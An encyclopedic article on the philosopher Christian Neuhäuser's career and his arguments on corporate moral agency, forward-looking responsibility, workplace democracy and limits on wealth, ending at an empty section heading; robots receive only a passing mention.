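# Christian Neuhäuser: career, work on responsibility and dignity, and writings on robots

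## Who is Christian Neuhäuser, and how did his career run?

Christian Neuhäuser (born 1977) is a German philosopher who has held a chair at TU Dortmund University since 2014. He works in ethics and political philosophy, mostly on responsibility, dignity and property. His first book argues that a company, and not only the people in it, can be morally responsible for what it does. Later books treat great wealth as a moral problem. Between 2012 and 2015 he also published three chapters on artificial intelligence and robots, in which he argues against holding robots morally responsible.

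### Studies, an internet company and a doctorate

Neuhäuser studied philosophy, sinology (Chinese studies) and sociology in Göttingen, Berlin and Hong Kong, according to his TU Dortmund profile page, *Prof. Dr. Christian Neuhäuser*. *About Christian Neuhäuser*, a speaker page from the Cologne philosophy festival phil.cologne, also lists political science among his subjects.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, gave him a scholarship for his doctorate. He also worked as a freelance copywriter and as a project manager at a large American internet company. TU Dortmund doesn't name the company or say when he worked there. Any link between these jobs and his later interest in what companies owe to others is guesswork.

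Neuhäuser received his doctorate from the University of Potsdam in 2010 with a dissertation on companies as moral actors. Suhrkamp, a leading German publisher of philosophy and social theory, released a book under that title, *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure*, in 2011. He also worked at Potsdam as a *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, a salaried researcher below the rank of professor, usually on a fixed-term contract.

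### Fellowships, Bochum and Lucerne

Neuhäuser held several fellowships before or during his time in the chair, though TU Dortmund lists them without years. One was at the ZiF, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld. Another, from the consortium Some Institutes for Advanced Study (SIAS), he held at the National Humanities Center in North Carolina and the Max-Weber-Kolleg in Erfurt. He was also a Mercator Fellow at SFB 700 in Berlin, a large research centre that studied how governing works in places where the state is weak. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, supports such centres, called SFBs, for up to twelve years, and Mercator fellowships let them bring in scholars from elsewhere.

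Two longer posts came before Dortmund. At Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Neuhäuser was an *Akademischer Rat*, a teaching and research position with civil-servant status, one step or more below a professorship. At the University of Lucerne in Switzerland he was a lecturer and *Studienleiter*, or head of studies. (A library catalogue for the study of religion, RelBib's *Neuhäuser, Christian 1977-*, has him as *Studiendirektor* in Lucerne. That is probably the same job under a slightly wrong name, since in Germany a *Studiendirektor* is a senior schoolteacher.)

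It is unclear exactly when he started and left each post, but there is one dated record of each. In the summer semester of 2012 he taught a course on responsibility in Bochum with Corinna Mieth, who holds a chair in practical philosophy there. The course is listed in her teaching record, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Prof. Dr. Mieth Lehre*, which does not include his position at the time. A German business-ethics journal printed his Lucerne office and e-mail address with an article it received on 22 October 2013 and accepted in revised form on 16 February 2014. That places him in Switzerland around the winter before he took up the Dortmund chair.

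The article also shows how Neuhäuser approached business ethics at the time. He had just published an introduction to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, and in *Amartya Sens Beitrag zu einer praktischen Wirtschaftsethik* (2014) he argued that German-speaking business ethicists had weakened their work by neglecting Sen. His main point was that Sen's kind of theory of justice leaves business ethics something to do, unlike that of the influential political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what the basic institutions of a perfectly just society would look like, including its markets, taxes and labour law. Neuhäuser reasoned that once those institutions are in place, a business has no special duties of justice beyond obeying the law. Sen starts instead from societies as they are, unjust in many ways, and asks which reforms would make them better. Under imperfect institutions, people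 and companies have some room to behave better or worse than the rules require, and business ethics is about how they use it.

Neuhäuser took a second idea from Sen in the same article, a criticism of the economist's model of a person who always pursues self-interest. Sen accepts that some people sometimes maximise their own welfare, but objects to making it a condition of being rational, because people plainly care about others too and it would be arbitrary to call them irrational for it. This matters for business ethics, which has to assume that one can address people in business with moral reasons and not only with incentives. Neuhäuser still wanted to keep incentives. Two rival schools dominated the German debate. Karl Homann and his students looked to well-designed rules and incentives, and Peter Ulrich and his students to reasoned moral debate within the economy. Neuhäuser proposed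 to treat the two as complementary, each useful for a different kind of reform, though he conceded that the schools' founders may not have meant them that way.

He kept ties to Bochum after his job there ended. In February 2014 he gave the opening talk at a workshop on responsibility and consumption that Mieth's chair held in Essen. His topic was three dimensions of the responsibility of consumers and companies, according to the programme in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Former Events*. From the winter of 2021 to the winter semester of 2022/23, he and Mieth ran a research colloquium with a third colleague.

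### The chair in Dortmund

Neuhäuser became a professor in Dortmund four years after his doctorate, which is quick for a German chair. In German, his post is a professorship of practical philosophy. Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Christian Neuhäuser* also used this title in March 2024, when he commented for journalists on a statement about climate justice by the German Ethics Council. The English version of his vita calls him Professor of Political Philosophy, but there is no sign that he changed posts. German universities use "practical philosophy" for everything that concerns how people should act and live together, including ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of law. The English title names the part in which he does much of his work.

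RelBib also lists him as managing director of the university's Institute of Philosophy and Political Science but doesn't give the years. He and Christoph Schuck, a political scientist at Dortmund, edit a book series on international politics that draws on philosophy and political science. Its fourth volume is Mieth and Cremer's *Migration, Stability and Solidarity*.

He is an editor of the *Zeitschrift für Wirtschafts- und Unternehmensethik* (*Journal for Business, Economics & Ethics*), which had published his article on Sen. He belongs to the Green Academy, a circle of scholars attached to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which also supported his doctorate. He was an affiliate member of Fair Limits, a research project on upper limits to what people may own or use. Fair Limits' *Christian Neuhäuser* describes his special interest there as combining the idea of limiting riches with that of a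 property-owning democracy, an economy in which ownership of capital is spread widely from the start and not merely evened out afterwards through taxes and benefits.

Much of his published work since 2014 deals with questions in both philosophy and economics. He has written several papers on workplace democracy, the question of whether employees should have a say in governing their firms, and others on fair international trade, inheritance tax and family businesses. He also co-edited two large German reference works, on justice (2016) and on applied ethics (2023), and wrote a short book on moralism, *Was ist Moralismus?* (2022), with the philosopher Christian Seidel.

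### Three research projects

TU Dortmund lists three funded projects on his page. They take up wealth, political order and the conduct of companies.

"The Deserving Rich" is a research project on how wealth in Germany arises and passes from one generation to the next. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private research funder, lists the grant in its project database as 798,500 euros, running from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2027. Neuhäuser works on the project with three researchers from Freie Universität Berlin: the philosopher Stefan Gosepath, the political scientist and economist Philipp Lepenies and the political scientist Martyna Linartas. TU Dortmund's *New Research Perspectives on Wealth* presents the four as partners, with no single head. The only other team members Freie Universität Berlin lists are two doctoral students, Laura Opolka in Dortmund and Isabella Pfusterer in Berlin.

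The project starts from the claim, made in its summary, that more than half of the wealth in most OECD countries (broadly, the richer market economies) is inherited rather than earned. Neuhäuser was more cautious when he spoke to his university's press office, calling it "a large proportion". If this is roughly true, the usual defence of wealth, that the rich have earned it, covers only part of what they own. The researchers therefore want to examine which arguments people use to show that wealth is deserved or undeserved, and how these arguments have shaped German inheritance tax over the past hundred years. They are not neutral on the subject. Neuhäuser holds that "extreme wealth inequalities constitute a threat for liberal democracies", and Gosepath has made much the same point.

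The project on political stability (2024–2026) returns to the Chinese side of Neuhäuser's education. It aims to bring together Chinese and Western philosophers, who according to the organisers have hardly discussed the subject with each other. The first workshop was at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026. DGPhil's *Political Stability as a Global Normative Concept*, a notice from the German philosophical society, announced a second for 23 and 24 July in Dortmund, supported by the DFG and held in partnership with Fudan's philosophy faculty. TU Dortmund's *Political Stability as a Global Normative Concept*, the announcement on the institute's site, lists ten participants, including Neuhäuser and Mieth, but names no project leader. Philippe Brunozzi of TU Dortmund handled the registrations.

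Almost everyone wants some political stability, but an unjust government can be very stable, and people who want to change it have to disturb the peace. So the participants ask how much weight stability deserves beside justice and legitimacy, and when disruption is legitimate. They also ask whether the answer depends on a country's culture and economy, and whether philosophers from different traditions can work together if they mean different things by "stability". Internationally, the question also affects human rights and humanitarian intervention, because a state that puts stability first may be less willing to let outsiders intervene to protect its citizens.

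Peter Königs, Neuhäuser and Christian Seidel, the co-author of the book on moralism, applied for and lead the third project, the DFG-funded *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance*. The DFG dates the project from 2024, and TU Dortmund dates it from 2025 to 2028. The grant is for three years, so 2024 may be the year it was approved. It funds three doctoral researchers, two in Dortmund and one at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Seidel works.

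Each of the three philosophers leads one part, as the Karlsruhe group explains in CompPhil²MMAE's *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance*. Seidel studies the person under surveillance, particularly whether being watched by the state can damage someone's ability to govern their own life even where it does not violate their privacy. Königs studies the effects on democracy, which he expects to vary with the purpose of the surveillance and with whether algorithms analyse the data. Neuhäuser studies the technology companies whose data and infrastructure governments rely on. He asks whether such a company has a right, or even a duty, to refuse to take part in ethically questionable surveillance. This brings him back to the subject of his dissertation. If a company cannot have moral duties of its own, any duty to refuse must fall on its managers, engineers or owners, and one would have to work out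 which.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of responsibility

Neuhäuser's arguments about companies and robots rely on a few terms that philosophers use more strictly than most people do. One everyday example is enough to explain them.

Suppose a woman agrees to look after her neighbour's dog for the weekend. On Saturday she leaves it in the car while she goes shopping. The day turns hot, and the dog panics, tears up the back seat and falls ill.

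The dog is a *moral patient*, a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Leaving it in the heat was wrong because of what it went through, and would have been wrong even if the neighbour had never found out. But the dog is not a *moral agent*, a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. People can scold a dog and train it to leave car seats alone, but it cannot decide to spare a seat because the seat belongs to someone else. The woman can, so she is a moral agent as well as a moral patient, like nearly all adults. Small children are like the dog in that how others treat them matters a great deal, but nobody can fairly blame them when they are babies.

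Responsibility also comes in two kinds. When the woman took the dog's lead on Friday, she took on *forward-looking responsibility*, the job of keeping the dog from harm. By Saturday evening she also has *backward-looking responsibility*. She is answerable for what has already happened, and the neighbour may blame her for it. If the weekend had gone well, she would have been the right person to thank.

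In her case both kinds of responsibility fall on one person, but they can also fall on different people. A passer-by who notices the dog through the car window is not to blame for the heat, but he still ought to do something about it. If he walks on, he can be blamed too, for leaving the dog there though not for putting it there. Because forward-looking responsibility can fall on people who had no part in causing a problem, it is useful for harms that have no obvious culprit. Neuhäuser took up such harms in a 2014 paper, which Philosophie.ch's *Christian Neuhäuser* lists as "Structural Injustice and the Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility". Structural injustice arises from the way a society works as a whole, often without any one person doing anything plainly wrong.

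It is harder to tell whether a company is an agent than whether a woman, a dog or a baby is. A company signs contracts, pays fines and apologises to its customers, which all look like the acts of an agent, but it has no mind apart from those of the people who work for it.

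## Can a company be morally responsible?

When Neuhäuser began his doctorate, he was certain that a company's responsibility could only be that of the people in it, shared among them in some way. He recalls changing his mind during the doctorate in *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure* (2011), the book based on his dissertation. There he defends the view that companies themselves can be morally responsible, which philosophers call corporate moral agency.

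### Footballs from Pakistan

Neuhäuser returns throughout the book to three real cases. In one, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse gave away 200,000 footballs in early 2008, before the European championship in Austria and Switzerland. Reports followed that children in Pakistan had made many of the balls for 39 Swiss centimes apiece. The bank's supplier had apparently subcontracted the work to rural families. Credit Suisse's code of conduct prohibited buying goods made by children, but the bank had evidently failed to enforce it.

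Many people who hear this will want to blame someone. Blaming the bank seems natural at first, but Neuhäuser admits that it then seems a little grotesque, like giving a long moral lecture to an animal that has no language. Blaming a person is no easier, because surely nobody at Credit Suisse knowingly authorised child labour. One can imagine a marketing manager who wanted footballs, a buyer who found a cheap supplier, and a lawyer who knew the code of conduct by heart but never heard about the order. Each may have done little wrong.

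Even when the public can name a person to blame, Neuhäuser doubts that this settles who is responsible. In early 2005 Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, announced a return of 17 percent for the previous year, a target of 25 percent and the loss of 6,400 jobs. Critics attacked Ackermann personally. Neuhäuser thought this made Ackermann look like a scapegoat for what the whole bank was doing.

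He also has a general reason for not leaving everything to individuals. Employees often lack information, the company limits what they can do, and it may be unclear who is in charge of what. In *Unternehmen zur Verantwortung erziehen* (2011), her review of the book, the philosopher Barbara Bleisch gives the example of a board member who realises that the company has damaged the environment but cannot make this public or release the money for repairs. Expecting that person to put things right alone would demand "moral heroism", which Neuhäuser thinks people are not entitled to demand of each other. The company is much better placed to bring the relevant information and responsibilities together.

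The footballs fit this description quite well. The harm was foreseeable in at least one sense, since the bank had a rule against child labour, but the person who ordered the balls may not have thought about it.

All this gives people a motive for holding companies responsible, but it doesn't prove that companies can bear responsibility. Christian List, a philosopher who believes that some groups can, makes this point in *Group Responsibility* (2019). Even if blaming only individuals sometimes leaves too few people to answer for a serious harm, and this is bad, it doesn't follow that a group must be responsible for the rest. It may just be an unfortunate fact about morality that nobody is. Neuhäuser therefore has to show that a company is the right kind of thing to blame.

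### How can a company act?

Neuhäuser holds that a moral agent must be able to act freely and to take up the moral point of view.

For the first condition, Neuhäuser starts from how people think at work. He draws on the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed what it means for people to intend something together. Two friends carrying a sofa upstairs, for example, each intend that "we" get it there. Neuhäuser argues that an employee of a clothing company instead thinks something like "the company intends that I, as its employee, do my part in selling clothes". The employee treats the plan as the company's and acts on it.

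Neuhäuser argues that a plan is really the company's, and not just one that many employees happen to share, because employees attribute it to the company in a collective process. This process cannot be reduced to what each employee separately attributes to the company. The plans appear in mission statements, strategies and annual reports. They also put pressure on employees, who feel obliged to act in the company's interest whatever they would prefer themselves.

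Neuhäuser argues that only groups with fixed rules and institutions, such as companies, churches, states and armies, can be agents in their own right and bear responsibility. He calls these corporate groups and contrasts them with mere collectives. In his preface, he jokes that although many people helped with the book, he alone has to answer for its mistakes because a mere collective can't bear responsibility.

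Neuhäuser goes further here than Bratman did. Bratman explained shared intentions by the interlocking intentions of individuals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), he did not claim that there is a group agent beyond those individuals that one could blame. Neuhäuser's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the plans belong to the company, and someone who thinks only individuals have intentions will resist that claim.

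### Can it understand a moral reproach?

The second condition sounds harder for a company to meet, but Neuhäuser points out that companies respond to moral criticism. They defend themselves, publish codes of conduct and set up programmes of "corporate social responsibility" (CSR), the term for what companies do for society beyond their core business. So they evidently understand the language of morality. They can do this because their employees can take up the moral point of view on the company's behalf, just as they sign contracts for it.

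CSR is awkward evidence of moral agency, though. In the same book, Neuhäuser complains that companies often treat responsibility as a cost-benefit calculation, and pay for benefit concerts and school projects to protect their reputation in the next scandal. A company that answers moral criticism just because it fears for its sales may have learned only what critics want to hear. Neuhäuser can reply that he needs to show only that companies are able to act morally. A selfish person who understands what morality demands but ignores it is still a moral agent.

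He also compares companies to small children, who need rules to learn to behave morally. He wants to reform the internal organisation of companies and the rules under which they operate, so that companies can practise taking responsibility. This is a sensible account of how to improve companies, but it is less helpful as support for blaming them, because people blame small children only in a limited way.

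Bleisch admires the book but has a similar doubt about its central step. Besides the way companies respond to criticism, Neuhäuser mentions that the law treats them as legal subjects, that some countries can prosecute them, and that the public already reproaches them morally. Bleisch thinks these points are not so much strict arguments as descriptions of what he seems to find in the real world. He calls his project "explicative", meaning that he tries to put common sense into good order. She sees a risk that someone else could put it into a different order that looks just as good.

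### Duties without dignity

The American philosopher Peter French defended corporate moral agency in a 1979 essay, "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He based his argument on a company's internal decision structure, the rules that determine who has authority over what and which decisions count as the company's own. On his view, a decision that passes through this structure is the company's decision, taken for the company's reasons.

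Neuhäuser agrees that a company can be a moral agent but refuses to call it a moral person, a term he reserves for beings with dignity and moral rights. A company cannot feel or suffer, so it makes no sense to say that someone has violated its moral rights. It is a moral agent but not a moral patient, the reverse of the dog in the hot car from the earlier example.

Neuhäuser thinks companies have plenty of duties but no direct moral rights of their own. This answers a common worry that talk of responsible companies will lead to talk of companies' rights. He is also unimpressed by "corporate citizenship", a fashionable term for the idea that companies are citizens with rights and duties. He remarks that if we took this idea completely seriously, companies would also have to be able to run for political office.

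List and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit published *Group Agency*, now a standard work on the subject, in the same year as Neuhäuser's book, so it is a parallel defence. Building on that work, List gives three conditions for holding any agent responsible: it must be able to make moral judgements and be guided by them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choice. None of these conditions is specific to human beings, and List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated robot could not meet them one day. He comes close to Neuhäuser on rights, giving a qualified "no" to the question of whether responsible groups must also have rights of their own.

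Credit Suisse does fairly well on List's test. It had made a moral judgement about child labour and written it down, it could have asked its supplier who was making the balls, and nothing forced it to give away footballs.

### Does blaming the company let people off?

The traditional objection is that only individuals can be guilty. The philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 because it means blaming people for what others have done. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. More recently, Matthew Baddorf has argued that collectives cannot be accountable because they aren't conscious. The German debate remained unsettled after Neuhäuser's book. In *Verantwortlichkeiten von Unternehmen* (2015), Schaper observed that companies have no mental properties and so, strictly speaking, cannot form intentions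 of their own, though people have strong intuitions to the contrary.

Neuhäuser replies that a strict individualist cannot explain how people in an office behave, since they guide their work by the company's plans. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a company has plans only in a manner of speaking. It is weaker against Baddorf, who can accept that companies have plans and still insist that blame requires someone who is conscious. Lewis's complaint about unfairness largely doesn't apply to Neuhäuser, who wants to blame the bank for the footballs rather than the cashier.

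A more practical worry is that managers will use the company's responsibility to escape their own. Neuhäuser holds that the two overlap, so a manager who knowingly buys from a factory that employs children is to blame along with the company. But he accepts that people inside companies act under pressure and can therefore bear only limited responsibility. Some employees will then be blamed less than if they had acted alone, which Neuhäuser would consider fair.

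His main argument for holding the company responsible as well is that if critics address only the employees, the company's plans stay as they are. The employees then face conflicting demands from their employer and from morality, and have to resolve the conflict by themselves. In the football case, the bank could dismiss the buyer and leave its purchasing rules unchanged, and the next buyer would be under the same pressure to find a cheap supplier. Blaming the company as well gives it a reason to change the rules.

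List's chapter includes a grimmer example. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had been sloppy at every level. Yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, partly because the law required them to find a liable individual first. List argues that the law treated the deaths almost as if a natural disaster had caused them.

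Neuhäuser would allow criminal law to apply to companies too, at least for environmental offences, provided that legislators introduce it through legitimate democratic procedures. Moral criticism needs no such procedure because it forces nobody to do anything. Campaigners who shame companies in public can prepare the way for such laws.

Companies usually raise a different objection, that competition leaves them no choice. Neuhäuser answers that human rights come before profit, so a company that could survive only by violating them would have to accept going out of business. He adds that real markets are rarely so strict. Companies often survive expensive mistakes, so they can probably also afford to behave more decently. They can pass the cost of better conditions on to customers and advertise the improvement, or agree on new standards with others in their industry so that no company is put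 at a disadvantage by acting first.

### Who should do what?

A company's simpler duty is to avoid harming people. Neuhäuser thinks companies must also help to relieve serious need, and he divides this work among them partly by ability. Drug companies should help to fight diseases that mainly affect developing countries, and clothing companies should work for better pay for the women who sew their clothes. He writes that it would be "unwise" to swap these tasks.

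Bleisch objects that being able to help isn't enough to create a duty to help. She asks why the drug company should do it rather than the government of the country concerned. She is also unconvinced by Neuhäuser's other criterion, that those who profit from an injustice owe something to its victims. Aid workers who look after war victims have their jobs because of injustice, but nobody thinks they have profited from it improperly.

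These are questions about forward-looking responsibility, and the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young had made them prominent. Young was interested in structural injustices such as sweatshop labour. She thought a factory owner who locks the fire exit should still be blamed, but that blame was unsuited to the wider problem, so she added what she called the social connection model. As Beck explains in *Two forms of responsibility* (2020), this model gives responsibility to everyone who takes part in the structures that keep an injustice going, including people who only buy the clothes. Their responsibility is to change those structures.

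On Young's account, the buyers of cheap clothes can share a responsibility even though their group is not an agent. They are what Neuhäuser calls a mere collective, with no rules, no common plan and nobody to speak for them. Because they can meet their responsibility only by acting together, the task for each of them begins with getting organised, for example by joining or starting a campaign or a union.

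Young's account is much less clear about how much each person has to do. She suggested looking at people's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act collectively. Beck agrees with other critics that these criteria are too vague, and points out that they can conflict. Oil-exporting countries, for example, have a lot of power to slow climate change but a strong financial interest in not doing so.

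Neuhäuser (2014) addresses this problem of dividing the work in *Structural Injustice and the Distribution of Forward‐Looking Responsibility*. His TU Dortmund publication list gives the paper under the title of the journal volume it appeared in, "Forward-looking Collective Responsibility", which French co-edited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the paper, Neuhäuser holds that fairness in these cases means that everyone does their fair share. He connects this with motivation, because people are more willing to accept a responsibility if they see others doing their part.

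Suppose ten clothing companies buy from the same district, and each could afford to pay a little more. A company that raises its prices alone may lose customers to the other nine and achieve almost nothing for the workers. If all ten pay more, none has to fear losing customers to the others. An agreement that assigns each company a share and lets the others check that it pays removes the best excuse for doing nothing. The industry-wide standards in the 2011 book follow the same idea.

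This leaves open what a company owes when the others refuse. People lose heart when others shirk, but that is a fact about motivation, and it may or may not excuse them. Neuhäuser held in 2011 that a company may not violate human rights even to survive. That is a duty not to do harm, and it is harder to say how far a company must go in making up for the help that others fail to give.

### Should employees have a vote?

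If a company has human rights responsibilities, someone inside it has to decide how to meet them. Neuhäuser and Oldenbourg (2020), in *Workplace democracy and corporate human rights responsibilities*, argue that this decision should be democratic, for two reasons. First, democracy tends to advance basic justice, so a democratic company is more likely to do what human rights require of it. Second, people who all accept human rights still disagree about how to put them into practice. A company that discovers child labour at a supplier might cancel the contract, or it might stay and pay for the children to go to school. Either decision is more legitimate if the company is under democratic control.

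The second reason seems stronger. Whether employees would vote for human rights is partly an empirical question, and they have some reason not to, because better conditions at a supplier may lower their own wages. The children in Pakistan would have had no vote at Credit Suisse either. Employees may still be more willing than shareholders to give up some profit, but that would need evidence.

Neuhäuser and Andreas Oldenbourg offer this argument from human rights as a supplement to other arguments for workplace democracy. They think it is necessary where a state is repressive or too weak to protect people, as many states are. In such places, a company may make decisions that would elsewhere belong to a government. Neuhäuser had also written about the connection between workplace democracy and self-respect in a 2018 paper with D. Jacob.

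Four years later, Neuhäuser and Oldenbourg (2024) turned to the power of companies more generally in *Introduction*, which opens a special journal issue on corporate power and political domination. They ask how to understand companies as social and political agents, how to analyse their power, and under what conditions their political role would be legitimate. Neuhäuser had spent much of his first book on the first question, and he and Oldenbourg had already proposed democratic control by employees as part of an answer to the last.

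## Why does he think great wealth can be wrong?

A company, on Neuhäuser's view, has duties but no dignity. People do have dignity, and his case against great wealth rests on it.

### Dignity and poverty

Dignity was once a matter of rank, so a duke had it and a farmhand did not. In a 2014 handbook chapter, Neuhäuser and the philosopher Ralf Stoecker described human dignity as "universal nobility", meaning that everyone now holds the rank that used to belong to a few. Everyone can expect the respect that goes with that rank, though it no longer lets anyone look down on others.

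This rank is closely tied to self-respect, a person's sense of being worth as much as others. Neuhäuser (2018) explains in *Wealth as an Ethical Problem* (in German, *Reichtum als moralisches Problem*) that to have dignity is to be entitled to self-respect, or at least to the social conditions for it, which include basic rights and decent treatment. He draws here on Stoecker, Peter Schaber and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people.

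Neuhäuser speaks of violated dignity only when a severe injury threatens a person's standing as an equal. Many injustices do not violate dignity in this sense. Someone who earns a high salary, but slightly less than a colleague for the same work, has a fair complaint, though hardly one about dignity.

Poverty in a rich country can be such an injury. A family may have enough to eat and a heated flat but no money for a school trip, a meal out or the cinema. Besides lacking goods, it has no part in what everyone around it regards as normal life. According to a 2019 review by the theologian Bernhard Preusche, *Reichtum gehört verboten!* ("Wealth Should Be Banned!"), Neuhäuser's 2018 book makes this exclusion from the majority's consumer society central to relative poverty. Neuhäuser also wrote a chapter on the subject in 2019, which TU Dortmund lists as "Dignity, self-respect and real poverty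 in Europe".

If this is right, economic growth may not help much. When the rich get most of the new wealth, the gap widens and more people fall behind. Neuhäuser thinks even people in absolute poverty can end up with more money but no more purchasing power, because others have gained still more and food prices have risen. How often this happens is an empirical question.

Dignity can then be a standard for judging who has too little, and perhaps also who has too much. Neuhäuser and Drees (2020) use it to draw both a poverty line and a wealth line.

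### Rich and too rich

One of the conversations that led Neuhäuser to write the 2018 book took place in Lucerne. The Swiss were debating a proposal to bar companies from paying their best-paid employee more than twelve times as much as their worst-paid full-time employee. To Neuhäuser's astonishment, a colleague agreed that this would be more just but found it too radical, and asked why the campaigners couldn't have started with a limit of twenty-five times.

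He also found that philosophers had developed their theories of justice mainly with poverty in mind. Some theories require only that everyone has enough, so they don't address what happens above that minimum. Others give priority to the worst-off. Neuhäuser tests this idea on two societies. In the first, the poorest people have 15,000 euros a year and everyone else is a millionaire. In the second, the poorest have 12,000 euros and everyone else has only a little more. The first society is better according to a priority theory. Neuhäuser objects that wealth and poverty are relative, so the gap itself affects what people can afford, as well as their power and status.

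Egalitarian theories do address great wealth, but he thinks they rely too heavily on a single value and focus too much on ideal societies. He instead proposes a form of limitarianism, the view that no one should have more than a certain amount of wealth. His version also sets a lower limit. In his view, a distribution of wealth that falls outside these limits injures people's dignity. He doesn't expect the theory to settle every question about fair shares.

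Neuhäuser considers people rich if they clearly have more money than a self-respecting life requires. According to Preusche, the book sets the threshold at 200 to 300 percent of average net earnings. The German government's report on poverty and wealth uses a similar threshold of two or three times the median income, as Burzan and Vogel (2023) note in *Reichtum*. People in a survey put the line much higher. They seem to have top managers and sports stars in mind rather than the director of the local savings bank.

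The savings bank director may be rich without being too rich. According to Preusche, Neuhäuser sees two ways in which wealth becomes a moral problem. It can systematically endanger other people's self-respect, mainly because money brings power and status. Or the owner can fail to use surplus money to help people whose self-respect has already suffered. This second charge could apply to people well down the income scale, since so many people need help. Neuhäuser seems to accept this, writing that many people who consider themselves merely well-off are also too rich. Sascha Münnich titled his 2018 review of the book *Friede den Villen, Krieg den Palästen* ("Peace to the villas, war on the palaces"), a play on an old revolutionary slogan about huts and palaces, though by Neuhäuser's standard some villa owners might also be too rich.

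Neuhäuser argues that companies can be too rich as well. A company is too rich if it clearly has more money than it needs to contribute to people's self-respect. He names Apple, which had cash reserves of over 250 billion dollars at the time.

In 2019 he published a shorter book, *Wie reich darf man sein?* ("How rich may one be?"), with a subtitle about greed, envy and justice. That year he wrote that wealth is not bad in itself and that the rich do not necessarily lead bad lives. He worries about the power and status that always come with wealth.

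### What should change?

Neuhäuser's 2018 book mainly criticizes the way whole societies are set up to produce ever more wealth, rather than billionaires. He connects this pursuit of wealth with climate change, unstable financial markets and the weakening of democracy. He calculates that dividing the world's 2014 output equally would have given each person almost 10,000 dollars for the year. He considers that enough to live on, partly because housing, clothes and food would cost less if incomes were more equal. So he doubts that a lack of total wealth explains why poverty persists.

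His main remedy is tax. Preusche reports that Neuhäuser wants to raise the top rate to 100 percent over several generations. He would also strengthen medium-sized businesses and education, make finance less dependent on global banks, and introduce a conditional basic income. Employers would split well-paid jobs that involve a lot of overtime, and everyone would work shorter hours. Wages would fall, but he expects prices to fall too.

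A 100 percent tax acts as a cap. Few people will go to much trouble to earn money they must hand over in full, so the tax may raise less revenue than a lower rate would. Neuhäuser later mentioned that economists often consider a top rate of about 70 percent efficient. That rate may be better if the aim is to pay for help to the poor, but someone who thinks great fortunes harm others merely by existing has more reason to choose 100 percent.

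Neuhäuser doubts that a single country like Germany could carry out such a policy. He thinks it might work at the European level, "if at all".

### The self-respect argument

In a later chapter, Neuhäuser (2023), in *The Self-Respect Argument for Limitarianism*, addresses philosophers who broadly accept the theory of John Rawls. Rawls thought that the social basis of self-respect was perhaps the most important thing a just society must provide. He also allowed economic inequality, under what he called the difference principle, if it benefits the worst-off. Doctors may earn more than cleaners, for example, if the higher pay draws people into medicine and the poorest gain from it. Neuhäuser thinks that Rawls overlooked a conflict between these two ideas. His argument has four premises:

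1. A just society must secure the social basis of everyone's self-respect.
2. Self-respect depends on equal standing, which means that society treats each person as a full member who contributes something of value.
3. Economic inequality above a certain level undermines equal standing.
4. Rawls's principles, as he stated them, do not reliably keep inequality below that level.

It follows that a just society needs an upper limit on income and wealth, besides a minimum.

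Followers of Rawls will grant the point about securing self-respect. The link between self-respect and social standing is more controversial, because some people keep their self-respect even when others despise them. Neuhäuser replies that the link is a matter of rights, not psychology. People who have no interest in religion still have a right to religious freedom. Likewise, people have a right to let their self-respect depend on how society treats them, even if they are tough enough to do without its respect. Society depends on cooperation, so its members can reasonably want respect for their part in it.

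He understands contributions broadly, so people with severe disabilities may contribute by making others happy. He also refuses to rank contributions, because doing so would bring back the hierarchy he wants to avoid.

Neuhäuser describes two ways inequality can damage people's standing. The first is through shared activities. If the richest fifth of society have far more money than the rest, they can take up pursuits that no one else can afford and present them as especially admirable. This lowers the standing of the poor, but also of the 30 percent of people who earn more than the median and still aren't rich, so he thinks fighting poverty isn't enough. The second is through status goods. People see a Rolex or a Porsche and assume that the owner is successful, clever and valuable to society. He compares this to the way some people take a doctorate in philosophy as a sign of wisdom.

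Neuhäuser offers little evidence for this premise, though it needs the most. He acknowledges that his argument assumes such status hierarchies are widespread, and he appeals to everyday experience and to the role of status anxiety in populist movements. But someone can feel outclassed by a neighbour's Porsche without losing any standing as a citizen. Even if the Porsche does harm, a cap on wealth might only shift the competition for status to titles, good addresses or good taste. It would help to know whether people in countries with lower top incomes care less about status.

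Some philosophers think Rawls's other principles already limit inequality enough, because large fortunes would corrupt politics and give rich children an unfair start. Neuhäuser answers that a country could protect its politics with strict rules on campaign donations and on politicians who move into business, and still have large differences in wealth. If the other principles do limit inequality, his argument adds a more direct reason to limit it.

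The same answer separates him from the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who started the current debate about limitarianism with a 2017 article, reprinted in *Having Too Much* (Robeyns 2023). She gives two arguments there. The democratic argument is that the very rich have too much political power, and it loses force if a country keeps money out of politics. The argument from unmet needs is that money above a certain level adds nothing significant to the lives of the rich and could meet other people's urgent needs, so it applies only while such needs exist. Neuhäuser's argument would still hold in a country with neither problem, as long as the rich could turn their money into rank.

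Robeyns has suggested that ten million euros is enough for anyone. Writing in 2023, Neuhäuser named no sum and left it to politics to set the limits on wealth, because they depend on which activities and goods confer status in a given society.

### Inequality, envy, desert and incentives

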